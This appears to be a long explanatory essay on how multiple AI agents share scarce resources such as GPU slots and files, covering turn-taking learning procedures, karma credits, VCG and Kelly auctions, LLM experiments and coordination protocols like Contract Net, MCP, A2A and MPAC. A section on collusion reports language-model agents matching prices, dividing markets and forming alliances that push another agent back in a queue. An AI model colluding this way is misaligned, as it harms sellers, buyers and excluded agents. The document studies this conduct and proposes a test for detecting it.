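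"First holder keeps it" is easy to follow, because an agent only has to check whether the slot is taken. It is reasonably fair if every agent has the same chance of being first and holders leave after a while. But an agent that checks the slot 30 times a second will nearly always beat one that checks every minute, and an agent that never finishes will keep the slot indefinitely. The rule also ignores need, so if C gets there first, its $4 job keeps out A's $10 job.

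### Learning whose turn it is

Fixed rotation requires agents to know how many others there are. Cigler and Faltings designed a procedure for agents that don't know this and can't exchange messages. They need only a signal that all of them can see and that keeps changing, such as the last digit of a share price. The signal has nothing to do with the resource. Each agent keeps a table with one entry for each of the K values the signal can take, and fills it in as follows:

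1. At the start, it enters a slot chosen at random for every value.
2. When a value comes up, it claims the slot in its table. If the entry is "yield", it watches a random slot instead.
3. After a collision, it changes the entry to "yield" with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone.
4. If it was watching a slot and found it free, it enters that slot in its table.

An agent that had a slot to itself keeps its entry, and agents that see the slot in use stay away. The first sole holder therefore keeps the slot, but only for that value of the signal. With three agents, one slot and ten digits, A might end up with 0, 3, 4 and 8, B with 1, 5 and 9, and C with 2, 6 and 7.

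Cigler and Faltings proved that the agents always eventually reach an allocation in which exactly one agent uses each slot at each signal value, and that this doesn't take long on average. This allocation is a correlated equilibrium. For one slot and one signal value, the expected number of rounds grows no faster than log N / (p(1 − p)). Each collision removes a fraction p of the remaining claimants on average, so their number falls quickly to one or zero. If it falls to zero, everyone tries again, which accounts for the factor 1 − p. With C slots and K values, the bound is of the order of (K log K + 2K) × C/(1 − p) × (C + (log N)/p).

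The outcome becomes fairer as the number of possible signal values increases. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness by the Jain index, which is the square of the sum of the agents' shares, divided by N times the sum of their squared shares, where N is the number of agents. It equals 1 if all agents get the same and 1/N if one agent gets everything. With C slots and K signal values, each agent wins a slot at any given value with probability C/N, independently of the other values, which gives an index of CK/(CK + N − C). For three agents and one slot, this is 0.33 with a single value and 0.83 with ten. To get above 0.95, the signal needs more than 38 values. With ten values, each agent still has a 1.7% chance of never getting the slot.

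Engineers who built the procedure into a real wireless network got two to three times the throughput of random access. The procedure works less well when the group changes. In one simulation, a quarter of the agents started together and the rest joined one by one after the others had settled on a division of a single channel. The last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times as much as the first if newcomers began by claiming at every value, and about a fifth as much if they began by claiming only about as often as an average member. Throughput also drops when agents forget. With 32 agents on a single channel, it fell to about the level of random access when each agent had a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of losing its table in any round. This matters for language-model agents, many of which start each session without a memory of the last.

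The procedure also assumes that agents are willing to back off. Suppose A and B alternate, but A starts claiming every night, and B gives up for good after three collisions. With c = 1, A has lost 3, but it now gains an extra 1 every second night, so it makes up the loss in six nights unless B finds a way to punish it.

*Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2019) adds safeguards against such bullying. Its agents follow much the same procedure, and any agent in a collision courteously backs off with a fixed probability. But the signal now repeats in a cycle of length N/R, rounded up, for N agents and R resources. Each agent may use a resource only once per cycle, and a monitor at each resource records who has used it so that violators can expect a penalty. For three agents and one GPU, the cycle lasts three nights, and the agents learn a strict rotation.

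The expected time to settle is at most of the order of N × (log(N/R) + 1) × (log N + R) rounds. In simulations, the agents settled more than a hundred times faster than with general-purpose learning algorithms, and the Jain index was exactly 1. Danassis and Faltings also proved that a sufficiently patient agent can gain almost nothing by deviating from courtesy. Collisions happen only while the agents are learning, and the regular turns continue indefinitely, so the early losses hardly matter to a patient agent.

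Less patient agents may do badly. In the simulations, a reward lost 1% of its value for each round of waiting. Four agents that shared two resources averaged a payoff of 45, but 256 agents that shared 16 averaged −23, which was worse than never taking part. Their losses from early collisions outweighed their gains from later turns. The monitors are also a limited kind of referee. They can work without access to the agents' plans and without deciding who goes next, but someone has to run them and enforce the penalties.

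### Language models at a crowded bar

The agents in these simulations ran a procedure written for the purpose. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) instead tested whether language models can learn to share from experience alone. It used the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994. Each evening, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full.

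In each of 43 runs, three or four agents played 30 to 100 rounds. Each round, every agent decided whether to claim one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two. An agent scored +1 if it claimed and the total stayed within capacity, or if it stayed out and the others exceeded capacity. Otherwise it scored −1. It saw the totals of the last five to ten rounds but couldn't send messages, and it didn't know that the other players were language models. Many agents had a personality in their prompt, such as cautious or optimistic.

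Mori and Johnson compared the agents with players that claim at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. With three agents and a capacity of one, each player claims with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody claims is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one player claims is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27, or 25.9%, is the chance of an overload. With four agents and a capacity of two, each player claims with probability 1/2, and an overload requires three or four claims, which has a probability of 5/16, or 31.25%.

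With four agents and a capacity of two, the smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5%. These results point at least as much to agents claiming too often as to the explanation Mori and Johnson suggest, which is that similar models draw similar conclusions from the same recent history and therefore claim together. Such correlation does make overloads more likely. But an overload requires at least three claims, so agents that made a combined average of two claims per round could cause one in at most two-thirds of rounds, however correlated their choices were. The larger models exceeded that limit, so they must have averaged more than two claims per round. In runs with three agents of the same personality, their choices were almost uncorrelated by the paper's own measure, yet optimists overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds and cautious agents in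 25%.

The scoring encouraged this because an agent that stays out scores only if the others overload the resource. Suppose all four agents claim independently with the same probability q and care only about their own scores. Claiming succeeds if at most one of the other three agents claims, and staying out succeeds if all three do. The two choices are equally likely to succeed when (1 − q)²(1 + 2q) = q³, which gives q ≈ 0.65 and an overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as such agents would, and only the larger ones did worse.

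The comparison by size is weak. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of them old by now. The runs also differed in personalities and in how much randomness Mori and Johnson added, and the two percentages come without margins of error. The 72.5% is also hard to reconcile with another result. At that rate, the average agent must have claimed during an overload in at least 54% of all rounds, but the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-player runs with large models in a group that averages 21%.

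### Do similar agents need built-in differences?

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 are better evidence that copies of one model choose alike. Since 18 of the 30 agents on the game project gave their branch the same name, any two of them picked at random had at least a 35% chance of a clash. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, a program that draws scenes by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself, although they were able to talk to one another. Results like these support an argument for building differences into agents:

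1. To share an indivisible resource, agents have to act differently at the same moment.
2. Copies of one model in the same situation choose the same action, or at least draw their actions from the same distribution.
3. Nothing else separates them before they act, such as a role, a message or a different past.
4. They will therefore collide every time if they choose deterministically, and at least one time in K if two of them choose at random among K options.
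5. To share reliably, they need either assigned differences, or randomness together with a way to act on the result, such as a ranking or backing off.

The fourth step follows from the first three by Yuan and colleagues' bound, so the dispute is about whether the second and third steps describe real agents.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers mixed evidence on the second. Two copies of a model played a single round without messages, and each was told that the other was the same model. In games that rewarded different choices, several small open models, including Gemma 3 12B, came close to the worst possible result, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well. Two copies can't reliably make different choices if they draw them from the same distribution, so Gemini and GPT probably used some difference between the copies, perhaps that one was player 1 and the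 other player 2.

A common reply to the third premise is that agents in real use are more varied. Anthropic expects this, since such agents will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. Variety makes accidental clashes rarer, but it can also make it harder to agree on a convention. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found this with a guessing game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. One agent sees a cat or a dog and can either switch on a light as a free signal to its partner or pay 5 to reveal the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. With no agreement on what the light means, paying is the safe choice and leaves the pair with 5.

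Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro settled on "light on" for cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog because that reading seemed the natural convention. A and B could fail in the same way if they agreed to alternate nights but A counted from the first of the month and B from the day of the agreement.

Hayler and colleagues got the pairs to choose the safe option consistently by adding the same written principles of coordination to every prompt. Such general principles are less useful for taking turns. When Yuan and colleagues tried similar instructions in their ball game, success rose only to 57%, because the instructions made agents reject any action based on an arbitrary convention. Taking turns requires such a convention, so a shared text has to specify one.

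Communication is the other way to keep agents from making the same choices. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on practices, but the agents that built the same two kinds of project could already communicate. Messages can replace built-in differences if agents use them to divide the work and have time to revise their choices, as the dining philosophers had with three rounds of messages.

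The third premise is usually false for agents with different owners, because they have different names, accounts and histories. They often lack a shared rule for using those differences, but a rule such as "odd nights for A, even nights for B" adds only a line to each prompt. Built-in randomness is more useful when agents don't know who else is claiming the resource. With either method, B gets its turn even on a night when A needs the slot far more.

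## Deciding who goes first when needs are private

If A is to go first on the nights when it needs the slot most, B and C have to know which nights those are, and only A can tell them. But A could claim a high need every night. A rule that gives priority to need therefore works only if agents have a reason not to exaggerate.

### Four grounds for priority

An agent may claim to go first because it asked first, because its job can't wait, because its job is worth the most or because it is owed a turn. Each ground invites its own kind of gaming:

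| Ground | Who gets the slots | How an agent can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Whoever claimed first | Claim every night in advance, before knowing whether there will be a job |
| Urgency | Whoever loses most by waiting | Call every job urgent |
| Value | Whoever has the most valuable job | Report a higher value |
| Entitlement | Whoever is owed a turn, for example for helping to pay for the machine | Run a pointless job so as not to forfeit the turn |

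A job's urgency, meaning what its owner loses if it doesn't run tonight, is easy to confuse with its value. In the example the two are equal, at 10, 7 and 4 for the three owners, but they differ when a job can wait. If A could run its $10 job tomorrow and still earn $9, missing tonight would cost its owner only $1, and both B and C would be more urgent.

A log shows arrival and entitlement, such as who claimed first and who ran last night, but urgency and value are known only from the agents' reports. If C reports its $4 job as an $8 job, it takes B's slot and the total falls from $17 to $14. If all three report the highest urgency they can, the reports carry no information and the agents might as well draw lots, which also yields $14 on average.

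*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980. The theorem applies when there are at least three possible allocations and agents may have any preferences among them. If a rule never rewards misreporting, and never picks an allocation when another would be better for one agent and no worse for the others, it must be a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks an agent and that agent gets its favourite allocation. If the agent has several favourites, a second agent picks among those. For the GPU slots, this amounts to drawing lots. The intuition is that every agent with a job prefers a slot to no slot, so if reporting a greater need improved its chances, it would always report the greatest need it could.

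There are two ways out. Agents can pay for tonight's slot with money, or they can pay for it with later turns.

### Paying for the harm to others

A mechanism is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting its needs. The best-known truthful mechanism is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, named after three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. Each agent submits a sealed bid, and the auction assigns the slots to maximize the total of the winning bids. Each winner pays for the harm it does to the other agents, which is the value they would have had without it minus the value they have with it.

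| Agent | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | Payment | Gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 10 + 7 = 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

If C bids 8 instead of 4, it wins a slot and B loses one. The others would get a total value of 17 without C but now get 10, so C pays the difference of 7 for a slot worth 4 and ends up 3 worse off. If C bids 6, it still loses, but A and B each pay 6. B can't gain by underbidding either. It pays 4 for any bid above 4, and if it bids less than 4, it loses the slot and the gain of 3 that came with it.

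This works because an agent's own bid determines only whether it wins, while the other bids set the price. If winners paid their own bids instead, B would want to bid just over 4, so it would have to guess C's value. VCG removes the need to guess if the auctioneer is honest and nobody bids under several names. It doesn't help an agent that misjudges its own needs. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes off-the-shelf language models as "notoriously miscalibrated" about their own chances of success and token costs.

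Finding the winners is easy when the slots are two identical ones, because the auctioneer only has to sort the bids. It gets hard when agents need combinations, such as a GPU together with a dataset and a build server. With ten different resources, an agent could want any of 1,023 combinations. Finding the best set of winners is then NP-hard (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019, *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*), so no known method is fast in all large cases. To calculate what each winner owes, VCG also requires the auctioneer to solve the problem again without that winner.

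The payments can be a bigger drawback. A and B pay a total of $8 a night, and the example has no seller to receive it. If the money leaves the group, the three owners keep only $17 − $8 = $9. Strict rotation leaves them with $14, and each owner is better off: A's owner gets an average of $6.67 a night instead of $6, B's gets $4.67 instead of $3, and C's gets $2.67 instead of $0.

Refunding the money in equal parts would bring back the reason to lie. C's share of the $8 would be $2.67, but if C bid $6.90, A and B would each pay $6.90 and C's share would rise to $4.60. C would need to know roughly what B would bid, because C would lose money if it won.

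When there is a seller, it may earn very little. Suppose C is away and a fourth agent, D, needs both slots together, for which its owner would pay $7. A and B win because their combined value of $17 exceeds D's $7. Without A, the others could get at most $7 of value from the slots, and B already gets $7 with A present, so A pays nothing. Without B, A would still get $10, so B pays nothing either. The seller therefore receives nothing for the two slots, although D's owner would have paid $7.

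Finally, a truthful bid measures what an owner is willing to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need. C's owner may value the slot at $4 because the job is unimportant or because $4 is all it can spare. Elokda and colleagues describe how people have resisted pricing for this reason. American toll lanes are nicknamed "Lexus lanes". Vickrey first proposed congestion pricing for the New York subway in 1952, but drivers entering Manhattan began to pay a congestion charge only in January 2025, at a peak rate of $9 instead of the $15 originally proposed.

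### Shares in proportion to bids

Bandwidth and other divisible resources allow a simpler auction, which the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed in 1997. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the resource equal to that bid divided by the total of all bids. If A bids $3 and B and C bid $1 each, they get 60%, 20% and 20%.

The Kelly mechanism is not truthful. Suppose that a network link is worth $10 to A, $7 to B and $4 to C, and that a share of it is worth proportionally less. In equilibrium, A bids about $2.42 and gets 59% of the link, and B bids about $1.70 and gets 41%. C bids nothing, because at these bids the whole link costs $4.12, more than it is worth to C. This allocation is worth about $8.76 in total, whereas giving the whole link to A would yield $10. A doesn't bid more because a higher bid also raises the price of the share it already has.

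The loss in this example is 12%. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that it can never exceed 25%, as long as each additional bit of the resource is worth no more to an agent than the one before. That condition excludes jobs that need a whole GPU, since half a GPU is worth nothing to them. In the worst case, the whole link is worth $10 to one large agent and $5 to each of many small ones. In equilibrium, the large agent gets half the link, so the total value is $5 + $2.50 = $7.50, compared with $10 if it got the whole link.

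Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested the mechanism with copies of Google's Gemini Pro in separate sessions. In the two-agent version, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent. In equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and gets half the resource, for a gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Agents prompted to consider only the current round settled on these bids, but those prompted to maximise their total over several rounds changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

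In a third version, the agents cut their bids together. In one run, one agent dropped its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder got only a third of the resource but still gained 0.57, more than before. It kept its bid at 0.1 to invite the other to follow. If both bid 0.1, each would gain 0.9. In all three runs the paper shows, the agents ended up close to the best joint result.

Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate if given the opportunity. The Kelly game is weak evidence for this, because the prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and laid out a strategy of signaling with a low bid, matching low bids and punishing high ones. The agents followed this strategy, but the experiment doesn't show that they would have found it themselves. Agents in larger groups also needed to see one another's individual bids. When they saw only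 the total, they behaved erratically and never got close to the best joint result.

Who receives the payments also matters. Both agents valued the resource equally, so its total value was 2 however they divided it. Lower bids therefore helped the agents only by reducing their total payments, which would fall from 1 to 0.2 if both bid 0.1. This is cooperation if the payments are pure waste, but if they fund the network, the agents are underpaying its operator.

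### Paying with later turns

Agents that meet repeatedly can settle who goes first without money. In a karma system, an agent earns credits by giving way and can spend them only on going first later. Censi and colleagues designed one for self-driving cars that meet at intersections. Two cars each bid some of their credits, and the higher bidder goes first and gives its bid to the other car.

The same idea works for three agents and two slots if both winners pay the agent that waits. Suppose each agent starts with 6 credits:

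| Night | Urgent jobs | Bids (A, B, C) | Who waits | Credits afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's | 3, 1, 0 | C, and receives 4 | 3, 5, 10 |
| 2 | none | 0, 2, 1 | A, and receives 3 | 6, 3, 9 |
| 3 | C's | 2, 1, 5 | B, and receives 7 | 4, 10, 4 |
| 4 | all three | 4, 6, 3 | C, and receives 10 | 0, 4, 14 |
| 5 | A's | 0, 1, 2 | A, and receives 3 | 3, 3, 12 |

C gave way on night 1, when it had nothing urgent, so it could easily outbid the others on night 3. A spent all its credits on night 4, so on night 5 its urgent job had to wait for two routine ones. An agent that calls every job urgent soon has no credits left to bid with.

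Censi and colleagues computed how selfish cars would bid and simulated 200 of them over 1,000 periods. When cars gave each future encounter 85% of the weight of the one before, the results came very close to those of a central controller that knew how urgent every trip was, both in the average burden of delay and in how evenly it was shared. Cars that cared only about the present bid everything whenever they were in a hurry and did much worse, though still better than with random priority.

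Under karma, an agent's best bid depends on its balance and future needs as well as on tonight's job, so the mechanism is not truthful. Karma also measures an agent's need tonight only against that agent's own need on other nights. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a model where agents meet in pairs. Most agents had an urgent need 10% of the time, but a tenth of them had one 50% of the time. This smaller group would have won 68% of its contests under a controller that always served the more urgent agent, but it won only 44% under karma.

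That result is helpful if the group is exaggerating its needs, but harmful if they are real. In the running example, A's slot is worth 10 every night and C's is worth 4 every night, so neither has a reason to save credits for a particular night. Under karma, they would then take roughly equal turns, for a total value of about 14 a night instead of 17.

Hoarding is a problem even among honest agents. When Elokda and colleagues mixed patient and impatient agents in the 2022 model, the patient ones bid slightly less, built up large balances and won somewhat more often. A small tax on balances, with the proceeds shared equally, removed the difference. The tax was 0.005 times the square of the balance, so an agent with 10 credits paid 0.5 and an agent with 40 paid 8. Censi and colleagues instead capped balances at 12 credits. A cap is simpler, but an agent that has reached it earns nothing by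 giving way.

If the winner pays its credits to the agent that waits, and the agents are impatient, one of them can end up with all the credits and the rest with nothing to bid, which makes priority almost random. Elokda and colleagues found that sharing the payments among all agents prevents this but requires some central bookkeeping. For patient agents, the two rules worked about equally well.

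A newcomer's starting balance is hard to choose. If D joins the three agents with no credits, it can't win a contested slot until it has waited at least once, even if its first job is urgent. If newcomers get 6 credits, as the others did at the start, A has a reason to abandon its empty account after night 4 and rejoin as a newcomer. Giving newcomers credits also makes everyone else's worth less, unless the credits are taken from existing balances. Starting at zero seems safer where opening an account is free, and sharing payments among everyone shortens the newcomer's wait.

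Some evidence suggests that karma works outside simulations. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports an experiment in which people gained more in total than under random allocation but less than the theory predicts for perfectly rational bidders. American food banks have for years bid for donated food with "shares" that they can't spend on anything else, and Elokda and colleagues call the system a major success.

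### Budgets and auctions for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents could use to bid for computing power, datasets and priority slots. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such auctions by an envy test, which an allocation passes if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. If the values 10, 7 and 4 are in such a currency and each slot costs 4 credits, the allocation to A and B passes, because both prefer a slot to 4 credits and C would gain nothing by swapping with either.

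When agents bid with equal budgets of credits instead of dollars, a bid depends on what else the user would have to give up rather than on how rich the owner is. This works only if the user could spend the credits on something else or save them for later. If the credits expired tonight and bought only GPU slots, all three agents would bid everything they had and tie.

Tomašev and colleagues present their idea as a proposal, without an experiment. They acknowledge that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid better and get more out of the same credits, and that people without agents would be left out.

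*Economy of Minds* is a working system in which a group of language-model agents solves a task together by bidding for the chance to act (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026). At each step, the turn goes to the highest bidder among the agents that consider themselves suitable. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its own step earns. Agents also pay rent, and those that run out of money are replaced by agents with modified prompts. Each newcomer's bid is set just above its strongest rival's so that it wins at least once.

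In the best-known result, a group of agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, improved from 15.9% to 57.0% on mathematics problems in its best run. A single agent with the same model scored 51.9%, which is better than the group's average of 43.9%. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, also reports the 15.9%, 57.0% and 51.9% figures.

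On financial research, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for the single agent. Without the auction, the group scored 48.0%, which cut its lead from 7.5 percentage points to 3. The score fell to 26.0% when the system stopped replacing failed agents, and to 33.5% when it stopped copying successful ones. These results show that selection by wealth can improve a group of agents. They can't show whether agents would bid honestly, because the agents didn't choose their bids, which were fixed when they joined.

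Gemp and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, criticise Economy of Minds for this and train small neural networks to bid on behalf of language-model agents. Each agent buys a half-finished task, does one step and sells the result to the next, and the last one collects the reward. In a market for answering research questions, agents using the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same model. A single agent using the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.8%, at ten times the cost per task. The market's success rate depended heavily on how the bidders were trained, and was only 40.0% with a different learning method.

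Their experiments also show how much auctions depend on competition. In a simulated translation market with only one bidder at some steps, that bidder could buy a half-finished task for almost nothing. Earlier agents then couldn't cover their costs, and the chain collapsed. A second-price auction, the single-item form of VCG, kept working only because the platform paid sellers the difference between the highest bid and the price, which was as much as $0.88 on a task with a $1 reward. With four competitors at each step, all the methods worked.

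But identical bidders gain nothing when there are too few slots for all of them. If A, B and C each valued a slot at 7, VCG would charge the two winners 7 each, so none of the three would have a reason to take part.

Gemp and colleagues programmed the agents in the second-price test to bid their estimated values, so the test didn't establish whether agents choosing their own bids would bid truthfully. The researchers also leave collusion among the bidders to future work.

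### When taking turns is collusion

VCG guards against an agent that lies alone, but not against agents that agree on their bids. Suppose the GPU has an owner who auctions both slots every night. If A, B and C bid honestly, the GPU's owner receives $8. If they agree that a different one of them stays away each night, the two that remain pay nothing, and the log of who ran and when looks the same as under strict rotation. As before, the agents' owners keep $14 a night instead of $9, and each of them is better off. When nobody owned the slots, this was an argument for taking turns, but now the gains come from money the GPU's owner would have received.

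The agreement, known as bid rotation, is easy to keep because the auction is truthful. A could break it by bidding $10 on its night off. To prevent this, B and C can each bid $100, which costs them nothing as long as A doesn't bid. A would then have to bid more than $100 to win a slot, and it would pay $100 for a slot worth $10.

Agents don't need a secret meeting to collude either. Anthropic's competing sellers from August 2026 matched prices to the penny using only a public listings board. When they had a private channel, one agent offered in the first round to "coordinate who covers which niches". Dividing up a market this way resembles bid rotation more than price matching does, because each seller gets its own part and leaves the rest alone. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language-model agents also divided up markets without being told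 to collude.

Collusion is not inevitable, however. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pricing game 15 times with three sellers that could message one another. They counted a run as collusion if prices rose or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a plain prompt, none of five with advice to think long-term, and three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking personality.

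Huang and colleagues also saw something close to bid rotation in an experiment with a single GPU, which cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Three agents each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. They queued in the order A, B, C, but an agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front. A moved C to the front in four of six trials and never moved B. In one log, A gave its reason as "Creating an ally". C often did the same for A, and the two then used all 20 hours at the lower price and finished their jobs, while B couldn't afford to finish.

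The alliance completed two jobs, while the original order would have completed none. In that order, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours, leaving too little cheap time for anyone's second stage, and none of the agents could have afforded to finish. But B would have finished its first stage and earned a $500 bonus, so A and C gained partly at B's expense. When moving another agent forward cost $80, the alliance ended once C had returned A's favour. A then finished its job and had no reason to pay for C again, so C completed only its first stage.

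Taking turns is fair unless it leaves someone outside the arrangement worse off without their agreement, in which case it is collusion. To check whether outsiders are worse off, we can compare what they get under the arrangement with what they would get if each agent followed the published rules independently.

| Arrangement | Outsider who loses | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C rotate slots that nobody sells | None | Fair turn-taking |
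| They rotate their bids in the owner's auction | The owner, $8 a night | Collusion, unless the owner agreed |
| They rotate and keep out a newcomer, D | D | Collusion, unless D agreed |
| A and C move each other up the GPU queue | B | Collusion |
| Sellers match one another's high prices | The buyers | Collusion |

The test applies whether or not the arrangement is secret, because buyers pay just as much when sellers match high prices in public. Secrecy is still a warning sign, since agents have little reason to hide an arrangement from people who would agree to it.

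The test is hard to apply because it requires working out what independent bidding would have produced, which depends on private values. If C doesn't bid on Tuesday, it may be keeping an agreement or it may have no job. C's owner could check for waiting jobs, but the GPU's owner can't. A minimum price is a cruder defence, but it doesn't require proof of collusion. At $4 a slot, the GPU's owner would receive $8 a night even if the agents rotated their bids. To choose that figure, though, the GPU's owner would have to know roughly what a slot is worth to C.

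## Announcing claims and settling overlaps by message

Auctions, credits and turn-taking all require agents to tell one another what they want. If a coding agent announces "I'm taking auth.py", it could mean the whole file or one function, for ten minutes or all day. A usable claim specifies the resource, the scope (which part or how much of it), the duration, the priority and the sender. Other agents need the scope to tell whether two claims overlap, and the duration to tell an abandoned claim from an active one. Priority is the hardest to interpret. Smith (1980) noted in *The Contract Net Protocol* that a priority number works only if everyone agrees on what is important and importance can be measured on a single scale.

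Agents also have to agree on how binding a message is. An agent that wants to edit auth.py might send any of these:

| Act | Message | What the sender owes | What the others owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce | "I plan to edit auth.py until 3 p.m." | An update if the plan changes | Nothing, though they may object |
| Request | "May I edit auth.py until 3 p.m.?" | To wait for an answer | An answer |
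| Reserve | "I hold auth.py until 3 p.m.", after a yes | To release the file on time | To stay out of the file |
| Commit | "I have changed auth.py, and here is the new version" | An accurate account of the change | To work from the new version |

Here, "commit" means to make a change final, as programmers use the word, rather than to promise something. The same message can do different things under different rules. When A posts "slot 1, ten to six" in the log, the post is a reservation if the agents have agreed that the first post wins the slot, and only an announcement otherwise.

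### Call, bid and award

Smith's Contract Net is an early protocol for matching tasks with machines by message. He designed it for computers that solve a problem together, such as a network of sensors that maps traffic. The agent with a task calls for bids, and the agents with free resources submit them, so the roles are the reverse of those in an auction for GPU slots. If A has a job and several machines have GPUs, the exchange goes like this:

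1. A broadcasts a call. It briefly describes the job and gives the requirements for bidders, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. Each machine that meets the requirements ranks the job against other open calls. When it is idle, it can bid on the one it likes best.
3. A ranks the bids as they come in. It can accept a satisfactory bid at once or wait for the deadline. If nobody bids, it can repeat the call.
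4. A sends the winner an award with the data it needs to start. The losers hear nothing.
5. The winner does the job and reports the result. A can cancel the job at any time.

Every machine can call for bids on some tasks while bidding on others. If a call gets no bids, the sender can ask for immediate replies to find out whether the machines are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. It would make sense to repeat the call later if they are busy and to relax the requirements if they are ineligible.

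The protocol is weakest between bid and award, when a machine with one free slot can bid on both A's job and B's and win both. In Smith's version, bids are binding and the machine queues the jobs in the order the awards arrive, so B's job might start at 6 a.m. instead of 10 p.m. Smith considered letting machines refuse awards, but this takes at least one more message per job. He also considered allowing only one open bid per machine, but machines would then sit idle while waiting to hear whether they had won.

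Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001), in *The eager bidder problem*, studied this dilemma for agents that take part in many such negotiations at once. An agent that sets resources aside when it bids may turn down other work and then lose the bid, while one that waits for the award may end up with more work than it can do. Suppose each bid independently has a 30% chance of winning, and a machine can do one job at a time. If it bids on one job, it stays idle 70% of the time. Bidding on three reduces that to 34%, but 22% of the time it wins at least two jobs and can do only one. Schillo and colleagues compared several strategies and found that none was best in every setting.

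A late start matters less if all the machines work on the same problem, as Smith's did. If the machines have different owners, each owner has a reason to have its machine bid on every task and let the customers wait.

### What MCP and A2A leave open

Agents now send many of their messages using two open standards, neither of which has a rule for competing claims. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another.

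The version of MCP released on 28 July no longer keeps sessions, so every request stands on its own (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To keep state between calls, a tool can give the agent a handle, which the agent sends back with its next request. A GPU scheduler could use such a handle as a reservation number, but its developers would have to decide what the number entitles its holder to. Qian and colleagues point out that MCP has no rule for what happens when two agents call the same tool at the same time. This may change, since messaging for agents is one of five priorities in MCP's latest roadmap, according to Blanco's *Hoja de ruta MCP 2026* (2026).

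A2A version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and the software listed for November in MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still uses it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that it standardises tasks, messages, artifacts (what a task produces) and the cards that describe agents. The agent that receives a task can reject it, ask for more information or report that it is working. The agent that sent the task cannot see the receiver's plans, tools or memory.

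The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page describes A2A as a way for agents from different organisations to work together, and in Ghumare's example a planning agent delegates a route to a vendor's agent that it has never encountered. Qian and colleagues' description of A2A as a protocol for agents with a single principal is therefore too narrow. A2A does, however, assume that one agent wants another to do something for it. Alice's and Bob's coding agents both need auth.py, and neither wants to give the other its job. They could exchange messages over A2A, but they would still need a format for claims and a rule for overlaps.

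### Two agents and one file

Qian and colleagues designed MPAC to supply both. All the agents connect to a coordinator, which compares their claims and puts their changes in a single order, with the help of logical clocks. In one test, two copies of Claude played Alice's and Bob's agents and worked on a small web application with deliberate flaws:

1. The agents join the session, and the coordinator tells them its rules.
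2. Alice's agent announces its intent. The message contains a goal (the log-in fix), a scope (auth.py and auth_middleware.py), a priority and an expiry time. Bob's agent announces its clean-up of the same two files and models.py.
3. The coordinator compares the scopes and finds two files in both. It sends a conflict report, which names the agents involved and classifies the conflict as an overlap of medium severity.
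4. Each agent states its position. Alice's agent wants to go first because it is fixing a security hole, and Bob's agent agrees to wait.
5. Alice's agent commits its change. The message includes hashes, short fingerprints of a file's contents, for both the version it started from and the new version. The starting hash matches the current file, so the coordinator accepts the change.
6. Bob's agent tries to commit an edit that it made to the old auth.py. Its starting hash no longer matches, so the coordinator rejects the commit. Bob's agent fetches the new file, redoes its work and commits successfully.

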